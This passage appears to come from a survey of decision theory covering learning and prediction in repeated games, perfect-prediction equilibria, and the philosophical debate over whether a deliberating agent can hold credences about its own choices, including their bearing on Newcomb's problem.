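A rational player mixes only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. If one is even slightly better, she plays it for certain. Foster and Young imagine that after ten days B predicts that A will play heads with a probability of 0.127. Writing u for B's utility, she will mix only if

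0.127 × u(buying a cone) + 0.873 × u(eating chips) = 0.127 × u(drinking a coke) + 0.873 × u(buying a shake)

The model draws each of her utilities at random from a continuous range before play begins, so the probability that they satisfy any given equation of this kind is zero.

A doesn't know B's tastes, so his behaviour depends only on his own tastes and the past moves. B has no reason to base her prediction on anything else, including her own tastes, so it doesn't change with them to make the equation true. Ten days of play have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories, and each gives B one prediction and therefore one equation. Even with the equations from every possible length of play, the probability that her tastes satisfy any of them is zero. Neither player is ever exactly indifferent, so at least one of them makes a bad prediction every day.

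James Jordan had already used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who think only about the present. Players who care about the future are harder to deal with, because they might settle into complicated patterns that they could predict without mixing. Foster and Young's theorem covers them as well. Its conditions are:

- Two players repeat a game for ever. The game is close to a finite zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In every equilibrium of the zero-sum game, the players mix over all their available acts.
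- Before play begins, chance adds a small random amount to each payoff, independently and from a continuous range. Both players know how chance chooses these amounts, but each learns only their own payoffs.
- Both players see every past move.
- Each player is perfectly rational, which means always following a plan that is best given their forecasts. They may be patient or impatient, as long as they give later payoffs less weight than earlier ones.
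- They update their forecasts using only the moves they have observed.

If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain (in the sense of having probability one) that at least one player never learns to predict. Play also never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. Foster and Young allow a player who learns to predict to make occasional bad forecasts. If p(t) is the player's forecast for day t and q(t) is the opponent's actual strategy, the average squared error over T days,

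[|p(1) − q(1)|² + … + |p(T) − q(T)|²] / T

has to approach zero as T grows.

The proof for patient players starts from the assumption that both learn to predict each other. The game is nearly zero-sum, so neither can expect to gain much from the other. If one of them were almost certain to play heads on a particular day, the other could foresee this and exploit it. Both must therefore mix for many days in a row. But they can rationally do this only if their payoffs satisfy an exact equation, and the probability of that is again zero. This equation is more complicated than the one for B's snacks, and much of the proof shows that almost no payoffs satisfy it.

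The theorem limits what the players can learn about each other, but an outside observer may still find regularities. Suppose each player assumes the opponent will play heads as often as in the past, and chooses the best reply. In games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails then approach the equilibrium odds, and an analyst with a long record could predict them. In the version where the players care only about today, neither player is ever indifferent, so an observer who also knew their tastes and how they form predictions could calculate every move in advance.

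A Newcomb predictor is more like this observer than like A or B. The chooser knows it fills the box according to its prediction, but she doesn't see the prediction. She may hope it is wrong, but she plays only once, so she has no series of moves to react to. The theorem therefore does not show that a rational person's choice in Newcomb's problem is unpredictable.

### When players can learn

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had reached a more hopeful result in 1993. They considered players who begin by assigning probabilities to their opponents' possible strategies and then revise those probabilities by Bayes' theorem. If each player gives some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually following, the players will learn to predict each other with probability one. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a "grain of truth".

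John Nachbar argued that the condition is very hard to meet, because rational players tend to respond to their beliefs in ways that make those beliefs false. For example, suppose that in the game with prizes, A and B each think the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and at first treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In Foster and Young's ten-day example, A plays heads six times and B plays heads five times. By the standard formula, (heads + 1) / (days + 2), B now expects A to play heads with probability 7/12, or 0.583, and A expects B to play heads with probability 6/12, or 0.5.

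Unless B's tastes make her indifferent at exactly 7/12, she will play either heads or tails for certain, although A thinks her next move is as uncertain as a coin toss. A will also make a definite choice, which B doesn't expect. As their estimates change, both players switch between heads and tails, so neither is using the kind of strategy that the other thought possible.

Nachbar's criticism leaves open the possibility that some better set of beliefs would work. Foster and Young's theorem rules this out for the games it covers, since it applies to any beliefs and any way of learning from past moves. Kalai and Lehrer's result is still correct, but rational players in these games will almost never satisfy its condition.

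### Rational players who take perfect prediction for granted

Fourny and colleagues assume the opposite, that each player takes for granted that the others have correctly anticipated her choice and would have anticipated a different choice just as well. They call this "one-boxer rationality". The players look for an outcome that they would still bring about if everyone knew it in advance. Such an outcome is a fixed point, like an accurate public forecast.

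They find it by applying two rules. One is to discard any outcome if a player who foresaw it could make sure of something better by leaving the path that leads to it. The other is that a player takes a branch if every remaining outcome on it is better for him than every remaining outcome on the other branches. In the exchange between Peter and Mary, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Suppose that everyone knows Mary will cheat, which would leave Peter with −1. Peter would then walk away and get 0, so Mary would never have the chance to cheat. The players discard this outcome.
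2. Two outcomes remain. Peter gets 0 if he walks away and 1 if he hands over the goods, so he hands them over.
3. Mary has only one outcome left, which is to pay. Both players get 1.

Under the usual theory, both would have got 0. The difference is larger in a game where a referee puts dollars on a table one at a time, and two players take turns choosing whether to take the pot or leave it to grow. According to the usual theory, the first player should take the first dollar, but players with one-boxer rationality leave the pot until the last turn.

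Fourny and colleagues consider finite two-player games with no chance moves and no ties in either player's preferences, where each player knows all the earlier moves. They prove that every such game has exactly one "perfect prediction equilibrium", and that no other outcome is better for both players. Players who share this kind of rationality can therefore work out the entire game before it starts.

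Mary's step is the difficult one, because Peter has already handed over the goods when her turn comes, and she would get 2 by cheating and only 1 by paying. Fourny and colleagues reply that if cheating had been rational for her, Peter would have foreseen it and walked away, so she treats cheating as impossible. But she is like the person in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem who can see the million and still leaves the $1,000. Neal notes that even advocates of EDT widely think it rational to take both boxes in that version. One-boxer rationality therefore requires more of Mary than EDT does.

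Fourny extends the idea to games in which the players choose without seeing each other's moves. Such a game has either one equilibrium of this kind or none. If a symmetric game without ties has one, it is the outcome that Hofstadter's reasoning selects, so both players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Fourny adds that the players don't actually have to predict each other perfectly. They will make the same choices if they merely believe that they do, so the theory works without a real predictor. But if Peter wrongly assumes that Mary shares this belief, he hands over his goods and she cheats him. Even if he were certain that she is rational, he would still need to know what kind of reasoner she is.

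## Can an agent predict its own choice while making it?

In Skyrms's model of deliberation, the chooser has a credence about what she will choose and revises it as she thinks. Some philosophers deny that she can rationally have such a credence while deliberating. Isaac Levi's slogan for their view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". On Friday morning, Nadia may be 90% confident that she will order the fish that evening. On this view, once she starts to choose, she should have no credence about whether she will order it until she has decided.

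Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction. In the weak version, a person who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1. In the strong version, she gives them no probability at all. Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong version in 1977, and Levi defended both. Levi applies them only to the options a person is choosing among now, and says she can predict her later choices as she would predict a stranger's. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, points out that she can also be sure she will take exactly one of her present options.

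Spohn wrote that probably anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things under one's own control. Hájek (2016) disagrees in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*.

### A bet on one's own order

A standard way to measure someone's credence is to find the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet. If that price is $7 for a bet that pays $10 if it rains tomorrow, their credence in rain is 70%. This works because the bet has no effect on the weather.

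Now suppose that someone offers Nadia a bet that pays $10 if she orders the fish, also for $7. She slightly prefers the risotto, by an amount worth $2 to her. If she buys the bet and has the fish, she makes $3 on the bet and gives up $2 worth of pleasure, so she comes out $1 ahead. She should therefore buy the bet and order the fish, even if she thought a minute ago that she would probably have the risotto. The table compares this offer with two others. (The numbers are invented.)

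| Price of the bet | Prize if she has the fish | Price divided by prize | Profit on the bet | Compared with risotto and no bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | $10 | 70% | $3 | $1 better |
| $0.70 | $1 | 70% | $0.30 | $1.70 worse |
| $95 | $100 | 95% | $5 | $3 better |

An agent deciding whether to order the fish should accept one bet at 70%, refuse another at 70%, and accept a third at 95%. Her choices depend on how many dollars she can make by ordering the fish, so the prices she accepts do not measure how likely she thinks she is to order it. Spohn held that people reveal their credences through betting, and concluded that they have no credences about the acts they are choosing between.

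In Levi's version, the chooser bets on the option she already prefers. Suppose Nadia prefers the fish. A bet that pays $10 if she orders it is worth buying at any price below $10, because she can buy it, have the dish she wanted anyway and collect the prize. The highest price she would pay is therefore $10. If her credence equals that price divided by the prize, it is 1, so she is certain that she will order the fish.

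Levi then adds the weak version of the thesis. In his view, an option that the chooser is certain she will not take is no longer an option for her. If Nadia is certain that she will have the fish, the risotto is no longer available, and she has nothing left to choose between. The same would happen in every choice. Only the best options would ever be available, so a rule to choose the best could never exclude anything. Levi wants such rules to exclude some options, so he rejects the credences that led to this result. He claims that nobody should have credences about her present options that also determine which bets she accepts, though he does not claim that having them is incoherent.

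Rabinowicz objects that a person can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do either one alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, if Nadia might change her mind after buying the bet, she shouldn't pay $10 for a chance of getting $10 back. Levi answers that buying the bet and ordering the fish is a single option under her control, so she has no reason to doubt that she can carry it out. If she considers the bet on its own, he says, she is predicting her order instead of choosing it.

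Even if Levi is right, the argument may only show that bets are a poor way to measure some beliefs. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he would win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it, and his confidence would drop. The bet would change the credence it was meant to measure, but he had that credence before anyone offered the bet.

Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that could measure a chooser's credence without changing it. Nadia commits to a bet that pays $10 if she orders the fish, at a stated price, without any idea whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. This gives her no extra reason to order the fish or to avoid it. If her credence that she will order it is 60%, the bet is worth $6 to her. She would lose $1 on average if she had to buy at $7 or sell at $5. If she judges the offer by its worst case, she will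 agree only at $6. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely completely uncertain about which side of a bet they will get. But the example shows that a credence about one's own act could, in principle, affect which offers one accepts.

Hájek also attacks the step from having credences about one's own choice to the rules of rational choice being empty. Someone may be certain that she will choose rationally without yet knowing which option is rational. Until she finds out by deliberating, the worse options remain possible as far as she knows. A perfect reasoner might see the answer at once, but then she would not need to deliberate. Hájek also does not accept that foreseeing a choice removes the alternatives. A diner who is certain that she will have red wine can still order white. Levi's argument depends on calling an option available only if the chooser thinks she might take it, and people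 do not normally use "available" that way.

### Would such a credence be any use?

Spohn also had a simpler argument. A chooser picks the act she likes best, however probable it is, so its probability plays no part in her decision. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the evidential calculation uses the probability of the million if she takes one box and its probability if she takes both, but not the probability that she will take one box.

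However, a credence about the closed box brings a credence about her own choice with it. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, x her credence that she will take one box, and m her credence that the million is there. Then

m = R × x + (1 − R) × (1 − x)

If R is 0.9 and m is 0.74, x must be 0.8. So someone who is not allowed to have a value for x is not allowed to have one for m either. Rabinowicz notes that the strong version also extends to everything else that depends on the chooser's present options. But we don't need a value for m to work out what EDT or CDT recommends.

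Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He describes the predictor's accuracy as the probability that the chooser takes one box, given that the predictor predicted one box. An evidential theorist needs the reverse, the probability of the prediction given the act. To calculate that from Levi's probability, she has to know how likely each prediction is, and this determines how likely she is to make each choice. Levi's objection works against his own description of the problem but not against Neal's, in which R is already the probability that the prediction is right given the act.

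Rabinowicz and Hájek also think that these credences are useful. Rabinowicz suggests that they help a chooser decide what to think about, since she should spend little time on an unattractive option that she is unlikely to take. The credences also explain why some decisions are hard to settle. In "Death in Damascus", a man has to choose between two cities, and he will die if he goes to the one where Death, a reliable predictor, expects him. As he leans towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so the other looks better, and the same thing happens when he leans towards that one.

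Hájek's examples come mostly from game theory. In a correlated equilibrium, players base their moves on a shared signal, and the standard account gives each player probabilities for everyone's moves, including her own. In a "trembling hand" equilibrium, players allow for a small chance that someone, possibly themselves, will move by mistake. Frank Arntzenius's decision theory, which builds on Skyrms's model, also depends on a chooser's credences about her own options.

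The thesis also seems to require beliefs to disappear without a reason. Suppose that at noon Hájek thinks he is as likely to have red wine with dinner as white. When he starts to choose at seven, this credence has to disappear, although he has learned nothing that undermines it, and then return once he has decided. Other beliefs would disappear too. If he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry only if he goes to Iraq, he would have no credence about whether she will worry. Hájek also thinks choosers can obviously compare how likely they are to take some of their options. At a restaurant that offers shots of petrol, a diner who is still studying the wine list can judge that she is more likely to order the red wine than the petrol.

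Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps of this kind are common. (DARC is Hájek's name for the thesis, short for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) In their example, the detective Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler was the murderer. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is now walking in the garden, working out what it means. Reporting that she is 75% confident would be misleading, but she has no new figure yet. Liu and Price allow that someone could describe her as keeping the old credence with a warning attached, and think the choice of description matters little. Their reply makes the gaps less strange, but it doesn't explain why a chooser may not rank petrol below red wine.

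### Do Joyce and Levi really disagree?

The philosopher James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, rejects the thesis. In his view, a decision is partly a self-fulfilling belief about what one will do. As Nadia compares the dishes, she becomes more confident that she will decide on whichever looks better, and once she is certain, she has decided. Her confidence is itself evidence of what she will order, because someone who believes that she has decided on the fish will normally order it. She therefore doesn't have to match her confidence to her record of nine Fridays in ten. Joyce calls this principle evidential autonomy in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007). But he has also written that reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy.

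*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) argues that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. It traces Levi's side to Frank Ramsey, who thought that a person deciding whether to act is not trying to find out whether she will, because that is up to her. In his view, Nadia first intends to have the fish and only then believes that she will have it. Joyce thinks the intention itself involves a belief. Both agree that while she is choosing, she does not have to infer her order from evidence about her habits.

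Liu and Price explain this agreement by what the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. Someone who wonders whether she believes it is raining normally looks at the weather rather than examining her own mind. Likewise, when Nadia wonders what she will order, she looks for reasons to choose a particular dish. In *Heart of DARCness*, a guest at a bed and breakfast keeps wrongly predicting whether he will want toast the next day. The owner finally asks him both whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it. He can answer the second question only by answering the first, though he could still make an ordinary forecast about tomorrow.

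This removes much of the disagreement, but not all. Joyce argues that a free chooser can create evidence about her own act that outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and states of the world, and he concludes that Newcomb problems are counterexamples to EDT. Levi thinks that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem and so cannot count against either theory. They would still disagree about this even if they agreed on what to call a belief.

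### Resolutions that may fail

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks Hájek undermines much of the support for the thesis but overlooks its most plausible version, which she takes from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. In Hájek's examples, such as choosing a wine, the decisions are easy to carry out. Vavova considers a woman who is thinking about training for a marathon and has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will see the training through, she goes against her evidence, but if she believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. Anyone who marries or tries to stop smoking may face the same problem.

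She compares this woman with a runner who always keeps her resolutions but has a 30% chance of winning a place in the marathon through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first woman can decide not to give up, and the second has no such control over the lottery. If the first thinks about her 30% chance the way the second does, she treats something that is up to her as if it were not, and she may bring about the failure she expects.

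Vavova thinks the runner should still take the figure into account. A smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may try to do it without help in the middle of a stressful month. Deliberation therefore "complicates" prediction, in Vavova's word, since the same figure matters in different ways to the person choosing and to the bookmaker. Vavova is less definite about how confident the runner should be. Perhaps the runner is allowed more confidence than her record supports, although this breaks the usual rule that credences should match known chances. Or perhaps she should treat the figure as less secure than the odds of a lottery.

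Vavova defends something weaker than the strong version, since the runner in her example does have a credence about whether she will succeed. The example also concerns choices the runner will make over the following months, which Levi always allowed people to predict. Ramsey noted that someone can ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?" by thinking of her future self as a separate person. So while the runner decides today whether to sign up, she can estimate how likely she is to give up in February. But when she is deciding in February whether to get up and train, her poor record is not a reason to stay in bed.

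### When the chooser hears a forecast

None of this limits an outside predictor. Nadia's friend is not choosing her dinner, so even under the strong version he can be 90% confident that she will have the fish. Hájek finds it odd that an onlooker could have a credence that the chooser can't, since the chooser usually has better evidence, including slight inclinations that only she can feel. Liu and Price reply that while she is choosing, she learns what she will do by making up her mind, and this replaces the kind of inquiry an onlooker carries out. A Newcomb predictor can still use an onlooker's kind of inquiry to decide whether to fill the box, whichever side is right.

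The case is harder if the friend tells Nadia, while she is still choosing, that she has a 90% chance of ordering the fish. Hájek thinks that if she regards the friend as an expert on her behaviour, she should adopt his figure, just as she would adopt a meteorologist's figure for rain. Under the strong version, she may not adopt it. Liu and Price compare a phone that predicts its owner's choices from his past behaviour to one that predicts the rulings of an electronic line-calling system at a tennis match. However accurate the second phone is, the line-calling system makes the ruling. Similarly, the owner of the first phone can read its forecast, but he still has to decide and is responsible for what he does.

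In Newcomb's problem, both sides can agree on what to do with a forecast if they ask what it reveals about the closed box. Suppose that the predictor's accuracy is 0.9, and the chooser starts out thinking that she is equally likely to take one box or both. A second forecaster, who is also right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, tells her that she will take one box. Suppose too that, given what she actually does, whether he is right has no bearing on whether the predictor was. If she treats his forecast as evidence, her credences change as follows:

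| | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| She will take one box | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| The million is there | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| The million is there, if she takes one box | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The million is there, if she takes both | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The forecast changes her expectations, but EDT still recommends one box and CDT still recommends both, so she can ignore it without making a worse decision by either standard. If the second forecaster has instead read the predictor's notes and is repeating them, she learns that the million is there whatever she does. Both theories then recommend taking both boxes, even though this will make the forecast false.

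These calculations assume that hearing the forecast doesn't change how she chooses. It may if she likes to defy predictions, and *Does deliberation limit prediction?* adds that a defier who predicts himself well could face the same difficulty without a forecast from anyone else.

An agent can also take a forecast of its own choice too seriously. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a man who has come into some money and announces that he will gamble it away, though he agrees that repairs would be a better use for it. He says that he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. His evidence may be excellent, but he is treating a choice he can still make as something he can only predict. The forecast would be useful to him in a different decision, since expecting to be in a casino on Saturday gives him a good reason to pay the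 builder on Friday.
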